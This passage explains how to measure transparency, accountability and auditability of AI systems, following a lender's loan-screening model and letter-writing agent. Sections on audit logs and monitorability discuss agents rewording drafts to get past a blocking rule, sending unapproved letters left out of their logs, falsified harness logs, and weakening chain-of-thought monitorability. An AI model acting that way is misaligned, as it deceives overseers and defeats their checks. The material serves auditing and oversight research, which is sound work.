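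To comply with the draft standard, a system only has to reach level 1 for one group. A company could therefore publish a manual, offer nothing to the other groups and truthfully call its product compliant. Winfield and colleagues consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want companies to report the level for each group. They also want an ethical risk assessment to determine which levels are high enough, because a music recommender and a self-driving car need different levels.

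A yes-or-no test makes the grades fairly easy to check but limits what they measure. For example, an assessor can confirm that a manual exists even if no applicant ever opens it. The working group disagreed about whether explanations were always better than raw records, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors.

This second problem has become more serious since 2021, when levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now answer nearly any "why" or "what if" question in fluent prose, so a company can easily add the function. The standard's definition requires the answers to be honest, which is much harder to establish.

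### Counting what developers disclose

If the lender's agent runs on another company's language model, the lender may not know what data went into the model or who tested it for bias, and so may be unable to pass that information on. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, points out that poor documentation shifts the burden of assessing risks from the provider to the institution that adopts the model. It therefore also grades the documentation, using a list of items from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

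The Foundation Model Transparency Index makes a broader comparison by scoring the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots and agents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition, which appeared in December 2025 and covered 13 companies.

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model, how the company enforces its rules and whether it protects whistleblowers. A company gets the point if it has disclosed enough to meet the indicator's written criteria. It does not have to perform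 well, so a company that discloses enough about its carbon footprint earns the point even if the footprint is large.

To score the companies, the researchers used reports that seven of them submitted on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents and had an AI agent search them too. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check its results.

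Two researchers then scored each company independently on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. Finally, the companies saw their provisional scores and could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
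|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' reports, public documents for the rest | 40.69 | 95 |

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM had the highest score, 95, and xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest, 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outside researchers to replicate it.

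The two averages can't be compared directly, because the researchers rewrote most of the test. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered and only 9 were unchanged. Many indicators became stricter. A company could once get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities for which it specifically trained the model. Other changes made points easier to get. A company that does not know its energy use can now get the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has the figure.

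In addition, four of the 13 companies were new to the index. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49. Participation also fell, from 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18. Some of that drop may be due to the missing report and the new indicators more than to any change in Mistral's secrecy.

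Even so, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven received lower scores, and only IBM and Writer received higher ones. Changes in individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline than the 17-point drop in the average score, which reflects changes in both the companies and the test.

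For a lender choosing a model, the separate indicators are more useful than the total, because the total gives information about water use as much weight as an evaluation of risks, and the lender presumably cares more about risks. The lender might also check whether outsiders can reproduce a developer's tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish many evaluations but often disclose too little about their methods. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and such overlap can make a model look better than it is.

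A model that anyone can download is not necessarily well documented, either. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and all three scored below the average. However, open weights let the lender run the model on its own computers and test it without the developer's help.

### Testing the explanations of decisions

A developer could score 100 on the index without helping any applicant understand a refusal. To find out whether its explanations help applicants, the lender has to test them. The usual measures are fidelity, stability and human task performance.

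**Fidelity** is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. Suppose the lender wants to explain one refusal. A common method is to make many slightly altered copies of the application, run them all through the screening model, and fit a simple formula that reproduces the model's decisions on them. The largest terms in the formula then become the stated reasons, such as "high debt" or "short employment". If f(zᵢ) is the model's decision on copy i and g(zᵢ) is the formula's, the fidelity over n copies is

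fidelity = (number of copies for which g(zᵢ) = f(zᵢ)) / n

If the two agree on 184 of 200 copies, fidelity is 92%. Whether that is high depends on how the model's decisions are split. If the model refused 180 of the copies, a formula that refused every copy would score 90% without explaining the model's decisions. The lender should compare the result with that baseline, or include enough copies on both sides of the cut-off.

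A more direct test is to change the stated reason. If the letter gives the applicant's debt as the reason, the lender can reduce the debt in a copy of the file and run the model again. If the estimated risk barely changes, debt was not an important reason for this refusal. The test needs care because a model may combine several factors, and changing only one can produce an applicant unlike anyone in the training data.

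A convincing explanation can easily fail such tests. Readers can't see the model's calculation, so they judge an explanation by whether it makes the decision seem sensible. Suppose the model refused an applicant mainly because of a gap in employment after a local employer closed. A letter giving high debt as the reason would still seem reasonable, especially if the applicant does have debts. The false letter might even convince more people than a true one, since a single gap in employment looks like a poor reason to refuse a loan.

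At the lender, the risk is built into the system's design because the screening model makes the decision but the agent writes the letter. If the agent sees only the application and the refusal, it has to infer the reasons, and it will tend to give the ones lenders usually give. The company can reduce this risk by calculating the main factors from the screening model and passing them to the agent, but it then has to check that the agent reports them correctly.

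Letting the language model make the decision would not remove the problem, because its account of its own decision can also be wrong. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer, but recent work suggests that this text imperfectly reflects the processing behind the answer and may become less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

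**Stability** means that similar cases get similar explanations. If e(x) is the list of numbers that an explanation assigns to the factors in application x, one way to measure instability is

instability at x = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over applications x′ close to x. The top of the fraction is how far the explanation moves, and the bottom is how far the application moved. A large value means that a trivial change, such as $5 more income, can produce a very different set of reasons.

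For letters, it is simpler to compare the reasons themselves. The lender can divide the number of reasons two letters share by the number of different reasons across both letters. If one letter gives debt, short employment and a missed payment, and the other gives debt, short employment and low income, they share two of four reasons, so the stability is 0.5. The lender can also explain the same application twice, because language models and methods that rely on randomly altered copies may give different answers each time.

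Stability tests can also reveal unequal treatment that approval rates don't show. In Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage experiment, for example, one model gave the reason "Other" more often for minority areas.

Explanations can be highly stable without being good. A lender that tells everyone "insufficient score" has perfectly stable explanations. A model may also react sharply to small changes in its input, and a faithful explanation should then change sharply too. Stability is most informative when measured alongside fidelity, since an unstable explanation of a stable model probably comes from a fault in the explanation method.

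**Human task performance** is how well people do a relevant task with the explanation, compared with people who do it without. The task might be to predict the model's next decision or to spot its mistakes. Researchers often ask people how much they trust the system instead, which is easier to measure. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this a common way to assess the transparency of a model's results, and notes that studies consistently find more trust when systems give better explanations.

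Trust is a poor substitute for performance, because people should trust a bad model less once they understand it. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model. Such overconfidence can be hard to see in a simple accuracy figure. Suppose the lender's reviewers check 100 refusals, of which 20 are wrong, with these invented results:

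| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that reviewers reverse (of 20) | 12 | 9 |
| Correct refusals that reviewers reverse (of 80) | 8 | 3 |
| Cases that reviewers get right (of 100) | 84 | 86 |

The explanations raise overall accuracy by two points because reviewers overturn fewer correct refusals. But they also make reviewers miss three more of the model's mistakes, and catching mistakes may be the main reason for having reviewers. The lender can't say whether the explanations helped until it decides whether the reviewers' task is to improve overall accuracy or to catch the model's mistakes.

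Applicants need a different test, because they have no reason to predict the model's decisions about other people. The lender could show rejected applicants three possible changes, such as borrowing less, paying off a credit card or waiting six months, and ask which would have led to approval. It can check their answers by running the changed applications through the model. If people who received the full reasons choose no better than people who received only "insufficient score", the full reasons did not help them understand what they could do differently.

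## Measuring accountability and auditability

Accountability is a relation between people or organisations in which one party has to justify its actions to another that can impose consequences. Without it, a rejected applicant may understand exactly why the lender refused the loan and still have nobody to turn to if the refusal was wrong. The lender can be a party to this relation, but its screening model can't, because a model can't answer a regulator's letter or pay compensation.

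Assessors mostly judge accountability by checking whether an organisation has suitable arrangements. Auditability is a property of the system and its records, so they can measure it by counting what the records still contain.

### Eleven checks on an organisation

*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides accountability into three facets. Responsibility determines who answers to whom. Auditability provides evidence of what they did. Redressability gives people harmed by a mistake a way to have it corrected or to receive compensation.

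To turn the facets into checks, Xia and colleagues reviewed 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, such as government frameworks. They arrived at eleven "process metrics":

| Facet | Process metric | What an assessor would look for at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Roles and responsibilities | Contracts and job descriptions that cover every stage, from buying the model to monitoring it |
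| | Governance committee | A committee with varied expertise and senior managers on it |
| | Risk tolerance | A written policy on how much risk the company accepts |
| | Training | Courses suited to each job |
| | Capability assessment | Tests of whether staff can apply what they learned |
| Auditability | Data provenance | Records of where the data came from and how they changed |
| | Model provenance | Records of each version of the model and the reasons for choosing it |
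| | System provenance and logging | Records of decisions, settings and incidents across the whole system |
| | Auditing | Regular audits by insiders and outsiders |
| Redressability | Incident reporting and response | A channel for complaints and a procedure for acting on them |
| | Built-in redundancy | A fallback for when part of the system fails |

Under system provenance, the list includes recording why the company chose one trade-off over another. Redundancy fits the list less well, because a backup server keeps the service running but does not help an applicant the lender wrongly refused.

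Most of these metrics are yes-or-no checks because the documents that Xia and colleagues reviewed describe practices an organisation should have, and a committee or a contract has no natural unit of measurement. An assessor can check that it exists, usually by asking for a document such as an audit report. Xia and colleagues present the catalogue as a first step towards finer scores, and they had not finished testing it with users.

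Poor arrangements can pass a yes-or-no check. The lender could get a "yes" for roles and responsibilities by producing an organisation chart. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, such charts are not acceptable evidence of human oversight, and the evidence should instead include a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the conditions that trigger an intervention, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

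The lender can also count results. Suppose it gets 40 complaints about refusals in a quarter, and someone with the power to reverse the decision answers 34 of them within a month. A regulator learns more from this 85% rate than from the existence of a complaints form. The number of reversals is harder to interpret, because few reversals could mean either that the original decisions were good or that reviewers are reluctant to overrule the model. To find out which, the lender could have an outsider re-examine a sample of the refusals that reviewers upheld.

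### The problem of many hands

Several parties had a part in the 40 approval letters that the agent sent to people whom the screening model had refused. A developer trained the language model, and a second company supplied the software that runs it as an agent. The lender's engineers wrote the instructions, a manager approved the launch, and the operator changed a setting that morning. Each can point to someone else who could have prevented the mistake.

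This is the problem of many hands, which Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996 as a barrier to accountability for computer systems. Xia and colleagues list it with three other barriers. Errors in learned models can come from the data or the design as well as from faulty code, so they are hard to predict or to trace to one person. People also blame the computer, which draws attention away from whoever chose to use it. Companies claim ownership of AI systems while disclaiming liability for what the systems do.

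Xia and colleagues argue that generative AI involves "many more hands". Other companies adapt a general-purpose model and resell it, often through cloud services, so the lender may not know everyone who changed the product it uses. Control over the logs is also split between the supplier of the agent software, which determines what the software can record, and the lender, which decides which records to switch on, how long to keep them and who may read them.

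An applicant should not have to work out which company is responsible. The simplest arrangement is for the lender to answer to applicants for the whole system and then pursue its own claims against its suppliers. A supplier may ultimately be liable, meaning legally responsible for damage, but the applicant still has one party to complain to. But the lender will recover little from its suppliers unless it can prove what each component did.

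### What survives in the log

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026) starts from the verdict an auditor needs to reach. The auditor must establish what the agent did, in what context, whether its actions complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each of these five parts has its own metrics.

Suppose the lender's agent takes 200 actions in a day that matter for the company's policies, such as sending letters and changing application files. The log contains 180 of them. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

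action coverage = 180 / 200 = 0.9

To reconstruct an action, an auditor needs five fields: the time, the tool that the agent used, the exact instructions it gave the tool, the result, and who approved the action, if anyone. The lender's log has the first four but never the approver. Record fidelity is the average share of the required fields that survive, taken over the logged actions:

record fidelity = 4 / 5 = 0.8

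If an agent took 200 actions, a log that recorded only that it had used a tool each time would have perfect coverage but almost no fidelity. Recording ten of the actions in full would give perfect fidelity and a coverage of 0.05.

Coverage is hard to measure in practice because the lender's log has no trace of the 20 missing actions. The company can learn of them only from another source, such as the mail server's list of letters sent.

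Even complete records of individual actions can leave out the context. For example, an agent drafts an approval letter, an automatic rule blocks it, the agent rewords it, a manager approves the new version, and the letter goes out. If the log contains only the final letter, an auditor cannot tell whether this was a routine approval or an attempt to get around the rule. Nian and colleagues therefore divide each run into phases, which are unbroken series of steps of the same kind. Lifecycle coverage is the share of phases that the auditor can identify from the record, and gap burden is the total length of the missing ones.

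Suppose one application takes 20 steps in seven phases:

| Phase | Steps |
|---|---|
| Collecting documents | 12 |
| Screening | 1 |
| Drafting the letter | 2 |
| Block by the automatic rule | 1 |
| Redrafting | 2 |
| Approval by the manager | 1 |
| Sending | 1 |

A log that omits the block and the approval has a lifecycle coverage of 5/7, or 0.71, and a gap burden of two steps. If the log omits only the collection of documents, coverage rises to 0.86, but the gap burden is 12 steps. Neither number shows which phases are missing, and the block and the approval probably matter most here, though each takes only one step. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that lifecycle coverage cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Markers at the start and end of every phase might solve this.

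Attribution completeness measures the share of relevant actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain of responsibility, from whatever carried out the action back to the person or organisation that started it. It directly addresses the problem of many hands. For a routine letter, the chain might include the mail program, the agent and the operator, as well as a manager if she approved the letter.

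Of the lender's 200 actions, 20 are missing from the log and another 40 needed approval from someone the log doesn't name. The auditor can recover the full chain for the other 140, so attribution completeness is 0.7. The average recovered chain length is 2.5 links per action, with three links for each of those 140 actions, two for each of the 40 and none for the 20. This average is hard to interpret alone, because a long chain with a gap can contribute as much as a short complete one.

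### Signed and hash-chained records

These figures are worth little if someone could have edited the log afterwards. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of the evidence on four levels:

| Integrity level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link binds them together |
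| 2 | Hash-chained: changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed: outsiders can check the signatures without relying on the system that produced the log |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and it changes if the data change. In a hash chain, the program calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

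hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If an employee later alters entry 57, h₅₇ and all the fingerprints after it no longer match. But an employee who can rewrite the entire log could recalculate them all, so the chain gives much better protection if another party regularly receives a copy of the latest fingerprint. A digital signature adds a secret key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

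The levels are ranks, so a signed log is better protected than an append-only one, but the levels don't measure how much better. Signing a log late has limited value, because a signature added in June cannot show that nobody edited the March entries in April.

Nian and colleagues define a system as auditable only if it meets a threshold on every one of seven metrics: action coverage, fidelity, lifecycle coverage, gap burden, attribution completeness, integrity, and the share of policies that an auditor can decide. The time it takes to detect a violation or verify the log affects the resources an audit requires, but not whether the system counts as auditable. They give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so two lenders with identical logs could reach opposite conclusions about whether their systems are auditable.

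### How one missing field blocks a whole class of policies

Suppose the lender has ten written policies for its agent. Seven concern matters such as deadlines and recipients, which the log covers. The other three are about approvals:

- a manager must approve any loan above $5,000 before the agent sends the letter;
- only staff who have completed the lender's training may approve a loan;
- two different people must approve any exception to the cut-off.

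Because the log never names an approver, an auditor can't determine whether the agent followed or broke any of these three. Policy decidability is the share of policies for which the record permits an answer:

policy decidability = 7 / 10 = 0.7

Checking a log against a policy can give three results: compliance, violation or undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that the result is always undecidable if the policy requires a field that is missing from every entry that could help show whether the policy was followed. They acknowledge that this is not a deep result. For example, if the lender's log doesn't record approvals, it would be identical whether a manager approved every large loan or none of them, so no method of analysing the log could distinguish the two cases.

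The three policies would remain undecidable as long as every entry lacked the same field, even if the log grew from 180 entries to two million. Adding the field is easy, but it would only help with actions recorded afterward. Managers may remember some of the loans they approved last spring, but their recollections are much weaker evidence than a log entry.

The average fidelity does not show this problem. If each entry had lost one field at random instead, fidelity would still be 0.8, but about 144 of the 180 entries would include the approver, so the auditor could check the approval policies for most of the logged actions.

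Policy decidability also has a loophole, because a company with no written policies has no undecidable ones and by convention scores a perfect 1. The metric covers only structural policies, which a program can check from recorded fields. A rule that the agent must not reveal anything that could identify a customer requires a judgement about meaning, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules to future research.

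### Evidence on gaps, costs and recovery

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools that members of the group developed. None of the results measures the auditability of a complete system.

To estimate how common the gaps are, the study used a program that scans source code for security flaws. The program reported 617 findings in six prominent open-source agent projects and classed 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. These findings are only an indirect measure of the gaps, because a security flaw is different from a missing record. The argument for linking the two is that an attacker who can misuse a tool may also make its records untrustworthy.

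Nian and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on the problem, but a count of scanner warnings can also be too high. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, it automatically classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most of those reflected privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. Of the 617 findings in the six projects, 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

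The evidence on delay is more direct. A checkpoint called Aegis intercepts each action before the agent carries it out, compares it with the company's policies, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so an applicant would not notice the added delay. At 8.3 milliseconds each, the lender's 200 daily actions would be delayed by less than two seconds in total.

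That figure covers only the automatic check and excludes the time an action waits once the software refers it to a person. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped or held 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. At that rate, the lender would have two or three false alarms a day. Aegis only partly solves the problem of many hands, because it records which component carried out an action more reliably than it records which people and programs started it.

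The third experiment concerned missing logs. Nian and colleagues used a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of word fragments correctly. After the researchers removed every agent identifier, it still attributed 22–24% at the level of the agent, compared with about 4% at most for other methods. The method would be only partial help to the lender at best, who would have to install it before anything went wrong and could not use it to show who had approved a letter or whether the letter broke a policy.

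### Who writes the record

A log can be signed, chained and apparently complete, and still be false. The software that runs an agent, called its harness, passes messages between the language model and the tools, and usually writes the log too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found no independent check on such logs. Thirteen kept no record that an outsider could verify without trusting the harness. The other three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave the last one partial credit.

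They then tested whether a hash chain would reveal false entries in a log. They added a hash chain to aider, a programming harness, and made the software write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times. This is expected, because a hash chain shows whether somebody changed an entry after the software wrote it, and these entries were already false when written.

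Records can also be incomplete by accident. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and saved neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this or one other kind of rejection left gaps in 19 records. Such gaps may be uncommon in other harnesses. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

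Careful reading does not solve the problem. Three language models could name the fault behind a run from its record in 74–91% of cases, so the logs were useful for diagnosis. The readers did much worse when Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked whether anyone had tampered with them:

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Genuine records it called altered |
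|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three human readers | 37% | 10% |

A second, independent record worked far better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness, the model and the computer it worked on, and compared it with the harness's log. They counted ledger entries missing from the log as omissions and log entries missing from the ledger as fabrications. In a test with every rule fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine ones.

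These agents were writing software, so the lender would need a different ledger. Its mail server already keeps a separate list of outgoing letters, which would reveal the 20 missing actions if they were all letters. A checkpoint like Aegis could also be the second writer, if the agent can neither bypass it nor write to its log.

### Testing a company's claim

Suppose the lender advertises that "a person approves every large loan". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) sets out what the lender has to specify before anyone can check such a claim. The chapter shares some authors with *Auditable Agents* and extends its method from single actions to claims about many actions.

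An auditable claim needs four elements: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. The lender could rewrite its slogan as the claim that every loan above $5,000 for which the agent sent an approval letter in March complied with version 3 of its approval policy. The records would be the agent's log, a log of approvals from a system that another department runs, and the mail server's list of letters. The auditor finds the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, and names the missing record if it is undecidable.

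Zhao and colleagues add three conditions that matter particularly for agents.

Evidence of coverage must come from a source that the agent and its operators do not control. To prove this, Zhao and colleagues compare two histories. In the first, the agent sent only approved letters. In the second, it also sent one letter without approval and left it out of its log. The logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second.

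The approval must apply to the specific action. If the policy requires a manager to approve the recipient and the amount, clicking a generic "confirm" button is not enough, especially if the agent's own software recorded the click. A separate approval system should record who approved which loan. One approval can cover a batch of loans, which may reduce the temptation to click through requests without reading them.

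Integrity and completeness need separate tests. Signatures protect the entries that exist, but an omitted letter has no entry to protect.

As a result, a claim is easier to disprove than to support. A single unapproved letter contradicts the lender's claim if the log of approvals is complete. To support it, the lender has to match every relevant letter on the mail server's list with an approval.

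Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. For one email, the chat window had recorded a user's confirmation, but the authorisation server's complete log contained no approval, so the email contradicted the firm's claim. For another, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, so the verdict was undecidable because the approval might have existed. The mail system also showed four emails, but the agent's signed log had only three. The fourth remained undecidable because a person could have sent it from the same account.

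Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on a real system. It also leaves some questions unanswered even with perfect records. For example, an approval log can show that a manager agreed to a loan, but not that she understood the application.

### Record-keeping under European law

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require systems that the law classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use.

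These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk and belong to the earlier group, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. If the lender also did business in the EU, it would have to prepare for December 2027.

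The Act also requires a company that uses a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. Other laws can change that period, particularly data protection law, since a detailed log contains personal data. Financial institutions whose internal governance is subject to EU financial services law must keep the logs with the documents that law already requires. Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, have a similar duty under *Article 19*, according to activeMind.legal's copy of the text.

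Six months could be too short for a lender. A borrower may take longer to discover a mistake, and a pattern of unfair refusals may become clear only when the lender can compare a year's repayments. Regulators can cite the words about the system's purpose as grounds for expecting more than the minimum.

Article 26 also makes parts of the accountability catalogue compulsory. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell individuals when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

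The law is much less specific about what a log should contain. Article 12 sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and that list includes the people who verified each result. The lender could therefore keep an automatic log of events for six months and still be unable to show who approved a loan. A regulator might object that such a log doesn't meet Article 12's other requirement, that the system be traceable enough for its purpose.

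Technical standards may eventually specify the details. Zhao and colleagues report that by September 2026 the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

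## Why the numbers can miss the value they stand for

The lender can now report a gap in approval rates, the fidelity of its explanations and the share of its agent's actions that reach the log. Nobody can measure fairness, transparency or auditability directly, so each metric depends on assumptions about how it relates to the value it stands for. Social scientists face the same difficulty with concepts such as intelligence and democracy, and have developed ways to test such assumptions.

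### From a value to a number

Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) applied these methods to the debate about fair algorithms. They call an unobservable idea a construct, and a way of measuring it an operationalisation. One of their examples is socioeconomic status. A researcher who measures it by income assumes that people with higher incomes always have higher status, which is wrong for an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

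Even measuring income requires some assumptions. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up the wages a claimant received over one month, starting on the day of the claim. Someone with a monthly wage of £1,000 who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits.

Fairness is harder to measure because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute, who used conflicting fairness criteria, were really disagreeing about values. Because they argued in statistical terms, the people affected by the scores had little chance to join in.

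Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, separate measurement into four levels. Their main example is text that demeans social groups:

- The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning text.
- The systematised concept is an explicit definition. It might name certain groups and certain patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and say that the measure is the total number of times these patterns occur.
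- The measurement instruments are the means of counting, such as trained annotators and their written guidelines.
- The measurements are the resulting counts.

People who can't read code can still contribute to the second level. A disabled person might point out that the list omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often skip this level. For example, two widely used tests for stereotypes relied on crowdworkers without telling them exactly what a stereotype was, so the workers had to decide whether a true generalisation counted as a stereotype.

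### Tests of reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results in similar conditions, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach describe one test of reliability and seven of validity, mostly with cases from earlier research:

| Test | Question | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the result stay the same if the construct has not changed? | A respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next |
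| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | With income as the measure, a chief executive has higher status than a barista |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | COMPAS counts arrests, so it includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
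| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | A model that used costs to estimate patients' needs also picked up differences in access to care, and only 18% of the patients it selected for extra help were Black |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it leaves out? | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | Low income generally goes with poor health, but not among students from wealthy families |
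| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Schools manipulated the test results behind teachers' scores |

An assessor checks three parts of content validity: whether people disagree about the construct, whether the measure includes the right observations, and whether it combines them in the right way (structural validity).

Wallach and colleagues keep the seven validity tests but apply most of them twice, first to the definition and then to the instrument. If annotators miss a slur because the definition omits slurs, training them better won't help. Wallach and colleagues also warn that a measure can be valid in one setting and not in another, so a company has to repeat the tests when it borrows a metric.

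No measure passes these tests conclusively. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so someone has to judge how much evidence is enough. Wallach and colleagues call for stronger evidence when more depends on the result.

### Two tests of the lender's approval gap

If the lender defines fairness as equal access to affordable credit, the gap in approval rates has poor content validity as a metric because it counts every approval equally. In the week when the lender approved 310 applicants from group A and 255 from group B, the gap was 11 points. The lender could have cut it to four points, within the five-point limit, by approving another 35 people from group B for $500 each when they had asked for $3,000. Those people still could not have paid for what they needed. The metric also leaves out interest rates, waiting times and people who never applied because they expected a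 refusal.

To test discriminant validity, the lender can check whether the gap changes when its treatment of applicants has not. Suppose group B has 500 applicants. The lender approves 60% of the 350 with steady earnings and 30% of the 150 with interrupted earnings, which makes 210 + 45 = 255 approvals, or 51%. The next week, after an advertising campaign, 250 of each kind apply. The model approves each kind at the same rate as before, but group B's approvals fall to 150 + 75 = 225, or 45%. If nothing changes in group A, the gap grows from 11 percentage points to 17.

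The gap fails this test as a measure of how the model treats similar people, because it also depends on who applied. But someone who thinks a lender should help offset the effects of mass redundancies could count the extra six points as real unfairness. The lender has to write down its definition of fairness before either test can give a clear result.

### What practitioners report

In *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in industry. All ten considered qualities such as fairness and transparency important to a system's success, but could name few established ways to measure them.

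Habibullah's thesis also includes a follow-up survey, which 42 people answered at least in part. The researchers analysed up to 30 responses per question. The main obstacles were:

- 19 of 25 respondents (76%) agreed that missing baselines made measurement difficult, since a figure means little without something to compare it with.
- 18 of 27 (about two-thirds) agreed that uncertainty was a challenge in identifying, defining and measuring these qualities.
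- 16 of 26 (62%) saw a lack of awareness among engineers as a challenge, and 20 of 26 (77%) saw one among customers.

Interviewees and survey respondents also disagreed about what to measure. Eight of the ten interviewees set requirements for the model, whereas 21 of the 29 survey respondents (72%) set them for the whole system. If the lender's model were fair but the human reviewers favoured one group, the model could pass a fairness test that the whole system failed.

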